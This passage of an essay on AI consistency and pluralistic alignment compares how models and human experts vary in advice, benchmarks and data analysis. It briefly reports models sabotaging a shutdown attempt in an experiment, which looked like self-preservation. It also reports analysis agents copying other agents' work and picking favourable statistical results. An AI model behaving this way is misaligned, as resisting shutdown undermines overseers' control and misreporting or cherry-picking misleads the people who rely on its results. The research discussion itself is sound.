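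Many fields in which people ask chatbots for advice lack even imperfect data. Medicine has large samples for diagnosis but much less on what to do next, and the surgeons' survey covers only 19 cases. Law has old experiments and modern court records, but neither shows how today's judges or lawyers would answer the same question twice. In business, the noise audits covered a few cases at anonymous organizations and recorded prices, not reasoning. Ethical and policy advice has surveys of opinion, but these cover general positions, not what a particular person should do. Evaluators in these fields would have to collect experts' answers themselves, with written reasons and a second round some months later. To detect views held by one expert in ten or twenty, they would need 30 to 60 experts per question.

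## Whether a model should count as one expert or many

Twenty runs of a model could represent one physician answering twenty times or twenty physicians answering once each. Which of these the runs represent determines whether the model's answers to the triage message should split 20–50–30, as the physicians' did.

### Three readings of the same runs

On the professional reading, a model is like a single physician, who should give the same advice whenever the same case comes back, so variation between runs is occasion noise. Kahneman and Sibony go further and want different professionals in one organization to be interchangeable. Snoswell and colleagues apply a similar standard to moral advice. They think we should expect from a model what we expect from one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across morally similar situations, and mistakes that are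 at least reasonable. Two models could meet this standard and still disagree with each other, but a model that gives conflicting verdicts on the same case does not meet it.

On the sample reading, each run is a draw from a population of experts, so the share of runs giving each answer should match the share of experts who hold it. On the adviser reading, every reply should set out the range of defensible views, so its substance should change little from run to run.

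Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give technical versions of the sample and adviser readings. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment attempts this for people whose values differ. A model is *distributionally* pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a specified population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

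P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and P_H is the share of people in group *g* who give that answer. A model has *Overton* pluralism if its response covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. A *steerable* model follows whichever perspective someone specifies.

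Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the differences with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response covers expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility argues from that priority. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% across the three positions, a distributional model gives each position at the matching rate.

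Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, and Overton pluralism for advice. A developer who defends inconsistent medical advice by saying that physicians also disagree is therefore applying a standard meant for opinion research.

But their definition of a reasonable answer is too loose for medicine. It includes answers that significant parts of the population would agree with, so without further restrictions a popular mistake could qualify. For professional advice, the range should contain only answers that pass a competent check.

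The ranking of the three triage systems depends on the reading. System B, which always recommends a doctor within 24 hours, does best under the professional reading. System A, which matches the physicians' shares, does best under the sample reading. All three systems fall short under the adviser reading, because each reply names only one option.

### One patient who asks twice

Suppose a patient sends System A the same message twice. The first reply tells her to see a doctor within 24 hours, and the second tells her to go to the emergency department now. If the model follows the physicians' shares, the chance that two replies differ is

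1 − (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.62

A model that gives each answer as often as experts do will disagree with itself exactly as often as two randomly chosen physicians disagree with each other, which here is 62% of the time. This is fine if its answers are treated as a sample of many experts' opinions. It would be typical of a single physician only if every physician were equally undecided between the same answers. But a physician who sees the same case twice isn't as inconsistent as two random colleagues. Even for atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings somewhat more often than with one another.

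The patient can't tell from the two replies whether the medical question is open or the model made a mistake. She can also keep asking until she likes the answer. If she would rather not miss work, she has a 67% chance of reading at least once in five attempts that she can wait a week (1 − 0.8⁵).

The second reply did help her by revealing that the emergency department was a serious option, as a defender of the sample reading could point out, but a patient who asks only once never learns this. An adviser would tell both patients in the first reply, whereas System B would tell neither, and a patient who asked it twice might take the repeated answer as confirmation.

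### A thousand patients who ask once

Now suppose a thousand patients with the same symptoms each ask the model once. It tells all of them to see a doctor within 24 hours, and it later turns out that they should have gone straight to the emergency department. Every reply was defensible at the time, but if each patient had asked a different physician, about 300 would have received the right advice.

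The main worry about uniformity is that one model replaces many judges whose errors were at least partly independent. But the example relies on hindsight. Suppose there are two options, only one is right for everyone with these symptoms, and the evidence gives the first a 70% chance of being right.

| Advice to 1,000 patients | Expected number wrongly advised | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All get the first option | 300 | 1,000 |
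| 700 get the first, 300 the second | 420 | 700 |
| 500 get each | 500 | 500 |

Splitting the advice 70–30 rules out the disaster of advising everyone wrongly, but it gives 120 more patients the wrong advice on average. That may be worthwhile if a shared mistake does disproportionate harm, for example by sending more people to hospital at once than it can treat. If both options are equally likely to be right, splitting the advice adds no expected errors, because every split gives an expected 500.

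But a patient who is one of the 300 given the second option has a 70% chance of bad advice instead of 30%. A physician who owes her the best available care could hardly justify this by saying it spreads the risk across other patients.

Variety also helps people discover that the usual advice is wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) model this with people who each choose whichever of two options has the better average result so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees those results abandons it, and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, several groups that don't share results are more likely to identify the better option than one group that shares everything. In the thought experiment, none of the thousand patients went straight to hospital, so there is nobody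 to compare them with. A clinical trial would provide that comparison better than a chatbot with random answers, because the patients consent and researchers record what happens to them.

Randomness in a model's answers also doesn't make them equivalent to the opinions of a thousand independent physicians. If the model assigns high probability to a false claim, a higher randomness setting will mostly change the wording of that claim.

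### Monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, two of the critics Hedden and Raghavan answer, warned in 2022 about "algorithmic leviathans". A bad screening rule at one firm can keep an applicant out of one job, but if every firm uses that rule, it can shut the same person out everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and measures it separately from accuracy, because even highly accurate systems can concentrate their errors on the same people.

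The best evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used their results to recommend them or not. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected about 42% of applications, so if their decisions were independent, only about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected every time (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03). The paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted fewer complete failures than were observed.

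Models can agree more often than they would by chance without sharing errors. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and cases we compare. For example, competent recruiters working independently would repeatedly reject applicants who suit few jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the experimenters had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons independent employers would agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the correlation at pymetrics came from the shared vendor. One clear mechanism is that pymetrics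 reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance can count against that person at several employers.

A shared algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows this for two firms that hire from the same candidates. To illustrate the general idea with second opinions in medicine, suppose physicians are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and a model is right 85% of the time. The majority of three physicians is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but asking the model three times still gives 85% if it always repeats itself.

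Raghavan now defends monoculture against most of its critics. He and Hedden point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people stay unemployed however firms choose. If every firm prefers the same candidate, only one can hire her, so the others must move down their lists. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But sound advice isn't limited in number as jobs are. A model that misadvises one patient won't necessarily advise the next one correctly, so if it advises a thousand patients, it can misadvise them all. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields are structured differently from hiring.

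Their remedy, an ensemble, applies here better than their defense does. An ensemble combines the estimates of many algorithms into one score that everyone uses. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble did well because it used all the independent information in every decision. A medical service could combine several different models with physicians' recorded opinions and give every patient the pooled advice. Running one model twenty times would not provide the independent information this requires.

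### Lotteries and reasons

Some critics of monoculture want certain decisions to be randomized. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. If the hospital gives it to the first patient, the second gets nothing despite having a claim almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery in which stronger claims have better odds.

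Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when the claims are far apart, such as when the chances are 99% and 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider partial lotteries, which might give half of the places to the strongest candidates and draw lots for the rest among the next strongest. In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of the expected benefit led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

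The natural reply is that people are owed a reason for a decision, and chance is not a reason. Snoswell and colleagues hold that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves, and that a justification is valuable only if the person giving it would treat it as equally binding in similar cases. A model that gives different advice to two patients with identical symptoms may give each a good reason, but neither reason explains why the advice differed. The same problem arises when two defendants get different sentences for the same crime.

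A planned lottery can partly answer this objection, because the hospital has a reason for holding it. The hospital can tell the patient who lost that the two claims were nearly equal and that a draw gave both patients a chance. A chatbot's random sampling has no such justification, since nobody set the odds to fit anyone's claims and users don't know that a draw took place. Jain and colleagues likewise reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because it doesn't distribute outcomes according to people's claims and often leaves marginalized groups with bad outcomes.

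They would not randomize criminal verdicts, because a court has to judge each defendant without comparing them with others. Medical advice is usually closer to a verdict than to the kidney case, because telling one patient to go to the emergency department doesn't deprive another of good advice. If the department runs out of beds, the patients' claims compete, and the hospital should hold any lottery openly, after a chatbot has given each patient its best advice.

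### Matching the reading to the use

A model advising one person should convey the range of expert views and do so consistently. Someone with worrying symptoms needs a recommendation as well as a survey of opinion. A good reply might recommend seeing a doctor within 24 hours, add that a substantial minority of physicians would choose the emergency department, and explain which symptoms or concerns should decide between the two. All of this should stay the same from run to run. The recommendation may change if the patient says which outcome she fears more, and steerable pluralism is useful in that case.

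Listing several views can create a false balance. If one physician in fifty would recommend home care, listing it beside the other options makes it look equally credible. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that 2024 models struggled to do this.

For decisions about many people, such as who qualifies for a benefit, the professional reading fits better because applicants in the same position have the same entitlement. The institution then has to guard against shared errors in other ways, such as by having people or a different model decide a sample of cases independently. It can also record dissenting views, as Xu and colleagues recommend, to give appeals a starting point.

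Brainstorming needs variety, but a model that offers ideas in the same proportions as a population does is an inefficient way to get it. A few runs can easily miss a rare idea, just as a small panel of experts can miss a minority view. A user would do better to ask the model for a list of different ideas in one reply, and only afterward for each idea's merits. It is also a problem if the model gives different users the same ideas. Hedden and Raghavan note that people who create content with AI need to stand out from their competitors as well as produce something good. For example, a slogan is of little use to a bakery if the model has given it to every other bakery in town.

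The sample reading is right for simulating opinion. A pollster testing a questionnaire on a model needs minority answers to appear in realistic proportions. Sorensen and colleagues found that training a raw language model to be an assistant usually moved its answers further from people's. For the larger of two LLaMA 2 models, the distance from American survey responses rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 would mean identical distributions. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a good assistant may simulate opinion poorly.

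A model can match the overall split of answers perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one of two equal-sized groups chooses option A 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

### How a defensible answer can mislead

Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency, and a model firmly tells her to see a doctor within 24 hours, as half of the physicians would. Three in ten would have sent her to the emergency department, but the model mentions neither this nor the 5%, so she assumes that waiting is the only sensible choice and stays at home. She considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as a needless trip. At a 5% risk, the emergency department is the better choice for anyone who considers it more than 19 times as bad. Everything the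 model told her was true, yet she made a choice that conflicts with her own values. A grader who checked only whether the recommendation was acceptable would give the reply full marks.

Perfect consistency makes this harder to notice. Asking again is one of the few checks available to a user, and it can reveal a problem only if the answers differ. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice influences users' judgments.

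Training can encourage unwarranted decisiveness. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that when developers merge annotators' preferences into a single label, models get as much reward for a decisive answer where annotators disagreed as where they agreed.

Models can also recognize that a question is open without telling the user. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When the instructions offered a neutral option, the models' own answers were fairly neutral, but they took sides much more often when judging other answers or debating. GPT-4o often picked a side in preliminary tests without a neutral option, which few patients would think to offer when asking for advice.

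Developers can train a model directly to present several perspectives in a single response, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with one small model. An earlier system used a group of models and another model to merge their views. To test whether such a response informs readers, an evaluator could ask them what share of physicians would give the same recommendation. If most readers guess 90% when the measured share is 50%, the response has misled them, even if its recommendation is defensible.

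## Measuring inconsistency within a model

If a model is supposed to give the same advice to every patient with the same symptoms, an evaluator has to measure how often it fails to. The evaluator can repeat the same question, reword it without changing its meaning, or ask separate questions whose answers must be logically consistent.

These checks prove different things. Suppose System A recommends seeing a doctor within 24 hours in one run and going to the emergency department in the next. Chance is affecting its advice, but both answers may be defensible. If it recommends the emergency department only when the patient writes in a formal style, its advice depends on something medically irrelevant. That is more worrying, though a competent reviewer might still accept each answer. Now suppose System A puts the chance of any emergency at 5% and, when asked separately, the chance of a heart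 attack at 8%. A heart attack is an emergency, so we know without an answer key that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

If repeated runs of the same prompt contradict each other on a matter of fact, such as whether two drugs interact, this also proves that at least one answer is wrong. Different pieces of advice rarely contradict each other so directly.

### Repeated runs and rewordings

Variation between identical runs is easy to count but hard to interpret. A model may read an ambiguous question differently each time, or it may have no preference between two options and choose at random. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of each. In one experiment, models solving a series of problems often sabotaged an attempt to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. This resistance largely disappeared when the instructions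 said that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. In another, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes by writing 175 short, clear questions that have high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One user, for example, has had four beers and asks whether it is fine to drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that no single person could sincerely hold together. The measure of inconsistency is the entropy of the groups:

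H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. H is zero if all the answers are compatible, and *e*ᴴ is the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy. If we count System A's three recommendations in the triage example as incompatible, its 4–10–6 split has an entropy of 1.03, equivalent to 2.8 positions.

The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 positions. One dissenting answer among 20 gives an entropy of 0.20, so a model would average 0.06 if it gave one dissenting answer on three questions in ten and answered the rest consistently. The method did find serious inconsistency in a version of GPT-4.1 retrained to write insecure code, which averaged 0.89 and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

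The low scores don't show that the ordinary models would be consistent on open-ended tasks. Graham and colleagues selected questions on which a competent reader should easily settle on an answer, whereas the triage message leaves out details and has several defensible answers. They also acknowledge that no independent test confirms their questions are free of ambiguity and indifference.

To study rewording, they asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue. For example, the user asks whether driving barefoot is illegal in the United States and either offers a tip or makes a threat. They ran each version 20 times and divided the entropy into two parts:

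total spread = spread associated with the wording + spread within each wording

Suppose a model is asked the same question in two wordings, several times each, and answers "yes" in half of all runs and "no" in the other half. The wording explains all of this variation if the model always says "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, and none of it if the model splits evenly on both. An evaluator who ran each wording only once could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the wording.

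Each of the ordinary models took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where answers varied appreciably, including in the retrained models, most of the variation was between runs of the same wording. If a study runs each wording only once, apparent sensitivity to the prompt may therefore be run-to-run variation.

Translation is a more drastic rewording, and it may affect the grader more than the model. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. An automatic classifier scored how positive each answer was. In a statistical model of the scores, the language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for 1.5%. The classifier rated 36% of the English answers negative but fewer than 1% of the others. It was trained to classify sentiment on tweets,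 and English was the only one of the eight languages in the documented part of that training. We can't tell from the scores whether the models were harsher about brands in English or the classifier missed criticism in the other languages.

### Logically linked questions

ACCoRD, short for Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, tests whether a model's answers fit together on subjects such as philosophy and the future of AI, where most questions have no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe it alongside LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments. One run of a model might estimate the probability of a claim A, and another run the probability that both A and B are true. A and B can't both be true unless A is, so the answers have to satisfy

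P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, all of which require a model to give either probabilities or an order of preference. A model wrote the constraints and an automated process checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 (about 4%), and only these count toward a model's published score. Human checking matters because a faulty constraint would penalize a model for being right. For instance, if the question about B changed the meaning of A, a careful model could break the rule without contradicting itself.

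On ACCoRD, a score of 100 means perfect consistency and 0 corresponds to random guessing. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will reach the ceiling. The combined index gives LMCA a weight of 60%, and ACCoRD and a test of decision theory 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score that month, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly.

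A broken constraint proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The model's estimates may be inconsistent even on average, or they may vary by chance between runs. Suppose B is almost certain if A is true, so B should be at least about as probable as A. If a model's estimates of both probabilities average about 0.3, but each run is off by up to 0.1, separate runs will often break this constraint even if the averages satisfy it. Asking each question several times and comparing the averages would distinguish these explanations. But a user who sees only one run gets conflicting estimates in either case.

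Some violations are also worse than others. One way to measure them is to ask how much a bettor could gain from them. If a model prices a $1 bet on A at 30 cents and a $1 bet on both A and B at 40 cents, a bettor can buy the first, sell the second and keep 10 cents. Whenever the bettor has to pay out on the second bet, the first one pays too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this idea to several kinds of constraint, including

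P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.6 if A is true, it should give a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 that both are true, so an answer of 0.4 is inconsistent. By the paper's formulas, the bettor's best response is to replace the three forecasts with 0.53, 0.65 and 0.35, respectively. These are consistent with each other and beat the model's forecasts by the same small margin whatever happens.

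Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A model that answers 0.5 to everything never violates P(A) ≥ P(A and B), but it does violate the multiplication rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This is a reason to use many types of constraint. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests four others on simple facts: transitivity, implication, negation and mutual exclusivity. Even a model that passes all of these may give answers that are consistent but false.

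Making forecasts consistent also does little to make them accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) moved a model's probabilities for linked questions the shortest distance needed to satisfy every constraint. The Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the forecasts, barely improved. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance that a law will pass and a 0.5 chance that it won't. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.6 and 0.4. If the law passes, the sum of squared errors falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it fails, from 0.74 to 0.72. This reduction of 0.02 is the sum of the squares of the two corrections, so small corrections reduce the error very little. The procedure also has no information about which forecast was further from the truth, so it moves both equally.

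### Error-incoherence

When there is an answer key, evaluators can calculate how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January, start from a version of the error equation, error = bias² + variance, where variance plays the part of noise². They define error-incoherence over a set of questions as

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

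In the earlier dosing example, both doctors have the same mean squared error, but the one who always prescribes 14 milligrams instead of 10 has an error-incoherence of 0, while the one who alternates between 6 and 14 has an error-incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would appear as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on tasks that included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question.

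Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, the half with longer reasoning was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy. Combining several answers, or giving the model a larger reasoning budget, reduced error-incoherence.

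In October 2026, Graham and colleagues objected that the measure can give a high score to a model that hardly ever changes its answer. In the multiple-choice tests behind the results on model size, each run gives a single letter. The calculation assigns that letter a probability of almost 1 and each of the others 10⁻¹², then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities across runs as the model's central answer. Suppose eight of nine runs choose A, the right answer, and one chooses B. Before rescaling, the mean is 0.046 for A and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for B. After rescaling, the central answer is almost purely A, so there is almost no bias and nearly all of the error counts as variance.

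If *g* is the share of runs that give the right answer and *m* is the share that give the most common answer, error-incoherence for one question is approximately

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*)

When the most common answer is right, *m* equals *g* and the result is about 1, no matter how rare the errors are. Over nine runs, a model that is right eight times scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. A model that splits its runs evenly among three options, as random answering might, scores 0.940.

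The same thing happens over a set of questions. Suppose a small and a large model each answer ten questions 20 times:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer in all 20 runs | 5 questions | None |
| Right in most runs | 5 questions, 14 of 20 runs each | 10 questions, 19 of 20 runs each |
| Wrong answers | 130 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Departures from the most common answer | 30 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
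| Error-incoherence | 30/130 = 0.23 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

The large model is more accurate and changes its answer a third as often, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high because it correctly answers the five questions that the small model always got wrong. This removes 100 consistent errors from the denominator.

Hägele and colleagues partly answer this objection in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where they say explicitly that their measure is relative and that a model can make fewer errors while a larger share of them is inconsistent. This is true of the large model in the table, whose remaining errors are all occasional lapses. The value of 1.00 is a reasonable description of the kind of error that is left, but it is misleading as a measure of how erratic the model is. The paper encourages readers to interpret it that way by concluding that larger models are often "more incoherent".

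Hägele and colleagues also report similar results with other error measures, including the Brier score, but those results don't answer the objection. With squared error, if the runs on a question are split between the right answer and one wrong answer, the variance share for that question equals the share of runs that are right. A model that is right 89% of the time then scores 0.89, so this version also rises with accuracy. In the tests of Claude and the two OpenAI models, the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a letter, so the approximation above doesn't apply directly to those tests.

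Graham and colleagues then measured inconsistency in four other ways, including how often two runs disagree and how often a run departs from the model's most common answer. On both GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the larger models gave more consistent answers even on hard questions. The finding about reasoning length is more secure. Questions that require long reasoning tend to be harder, and error-incoherence rose on them even though lower accuracy would normally reduce it.

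None of this applies directly to questions without an answer key, because bias is measured from the right answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues instead measured the variance of the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. That variance partly reflects harmless differences in expression. When Graham and colleagues grouped answers by their embeddings, they found an average of 6.3 clusters per question, while their model judge identified 1.5 distinct positions.

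### AI analysts with the same data

Data analysis is a useful test of consistency on open-ended work, because human teams with the same data often disagree for traceable reasons. In 2026, several studies gave data analysis tasks to AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, or to models that wrote code for the researchers to run.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested six models on 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, and estimate how a department's reappointment rate varied with its number of appointments. Each model ran ten times on every combination of two ways of giving the instructions and four randomness settings, for a total of 480 attempts. Identical settings produced different estimates, even at zero randomness, and the estimated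 relationship was positive in some runs and negative in others. Most runs that produced an estimate showed no significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few would have led a reader to report one.

The differences came mainly from choices in preparing the data, such as how a model sorted the records or treated missing department names. The instructions left these details open, as a manager's instructions to a junior analyst might. The models also wrote their code without seeing intermediate results, so agents that can inspect and correct their work may do better.

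Instructions can push the results in a chosen direction. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts five personas, ranging from one that considered the hypothesis implausible to one explicitly encouraged to search for a favorable result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views, and by 66 points on a trial of AI coding tools. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most aggressive persona, compared with about 22% from the three that weren't seeking confirmation. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

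Political opinion had a clearer effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. The researchers told agents to be for or against immigration and had them study immigration's effect on support for welfare. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then selected one result to report. The two groups reported different effects, even among analyses that passed review and when the researchers had fixed in advance which quantity to estimate. Opinion may have mattered more here because an agent with a hundred results to choose from has more room to favor its side.

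The red-card question allows a direct comparison with people. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had GPT-5.2-Codex analyze the soccer data 100 times and answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Three data scientists scored the 29 human teams' reports on the same scale. Scores were above 50, meaning yes, for 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's. But the agent's scores formed two tight clusters, around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly, a difference the percentages don't show.

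To test the agent's stability, Rewolinski and colleagues changed the inputs in five ways, such as adding irrelevant columns, shuffling the column names, or telling the agent that the answer was probably yes, so the runs being compared weren't identical. The agent may also have known the published result, since Bertran and colleagues found in pilot runs that some agents recalled it instead of analyzing the data.

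Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the agent in a way that didn't require knowing the right answer to the original question. They shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relationship in the data, so the agent should no longer find one. It still sometimes gave a strong yes, because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favorable. The agent's answers supported a yes and differed clearly from its answers on shuffled data for only five of the 11 datasets, including the soccer data. Yet for every dataset, the agent answered yes in at least one run on the real data.

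Other comparisons with human teams are more reassuring. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) finds that on a social-policy dataset, agents' estimates were mostly distributed like those of human researchers, with one systematic exception. The agents could also reproduce a published study's qualitative conclusions, but matched its exact estimates only when they had its code.

### Can the agents settle their differences?

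In November 2026, Gao and Xiao published the most complete test of whether AI analysts can resolve their disagreements. They repeated the finance study of 164 human teams, this time with 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 based on Opus 4.6. The agents worked in isolated computing environments because some had found and copied other agents' work in trial runs without isolation.

The choice between dollars and shares drove the estimates of trading volume, but small computational choices could also reverse a result. For example, one measure of market efficiency is the correlation between successive price changes. Agents that used its absolute value found a median change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

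The models also differed in which measures they tended to choose. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used measures based on that correlation, while every Opus agent used a different measure, the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents based on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex estimates for volume spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for Claude. Someone who had used only Codex might have thought the question almost settled, but the estimates were close because nearly all the agents had made the same debatable choice.

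After reading written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the overall spread stayed almost the same. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Within the groups that converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80–99%, but mostly through imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A convincing argument in the reports for one measure should have moved the agents mainly toward it.

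This resembles the discussion test that Cooper and colleagues ran with human raters. The agents saw finished reports instead of debating, and other instructions might have produced better results. But their behavior shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat agreement between models that have seen each other's answers as a sign of accuracy.

### How model variation differs from human variation

The human teams in the original finance study also used a wider range of methods. Of those teams, 58% used an approach based on relative changes, which none of the 150 Claude agents tried. The agents all estimated a linear trend, perhaps because their instructions asked for an average yearly change. Even so, the spread between runs can understate how much competent people would disagree.

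Similar differences appear in simpler decisions. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University, describes a 2025 study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha that gave people and leading models the same scenarios involving risk and trade-offs. The models were much more consistent than people when given the same scenario again, but they often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario.

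A model can be right to change its answer sharply in response to a small change in the case. If a patient's chance of an emergency rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, someone who considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as a needless trip should change their decision. People who don't react may have overlooked the change. To call a model oversensitive, an evaluator has to show that the change shouldn't have affected the answer, which is easier for an irrelevant cue than for a new fact about the case.

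A model may look more dependable than a physician when it is run twenty times on one description of a patient, but its answers could vary widely across twenty slightly different descriptions of the same patient. The second test is closer to how people use a chatbot, because patients with the same condition describe it in different ways.

### When inconsistency does harm

Inconsistency can be harmless, as when two replies recommend the same action in different words. It matters more when it changes what someone does. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of an emergency at 4% in one run and 6% in another. A patient who considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as a needless trip to the hospital should go if the risk is above 5%, so the two runs would lead her to different decisions. A patient who considers it 50 times as bad should go if the risk is above about 2%, so she should go in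 either case. Evaluators should therefore measure both how far apart the answers are and how often two runs would lead the same user to different actions.

The harm is greater when users can't see that the answer depended partly on randomness. Suppose two tenants with the same lease and facts ask whether their landlord can keep the deposit, and a model tells one to sue and the other to give up. Both replies sound confident, so neither tenant has a reason to ask again. If the law is unsettled, a lawyer might defend either answer, but the tenant who gave up would still have lost the chance to sue because of a random draw she didn't know about.

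Asking the model how stable its answer is may not help. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and predict how many of 100 reasonable repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual share of 0.34 on real data but only 0.18 on shuffled data, where there was nothing to find and a confident yes would have been most misleading.

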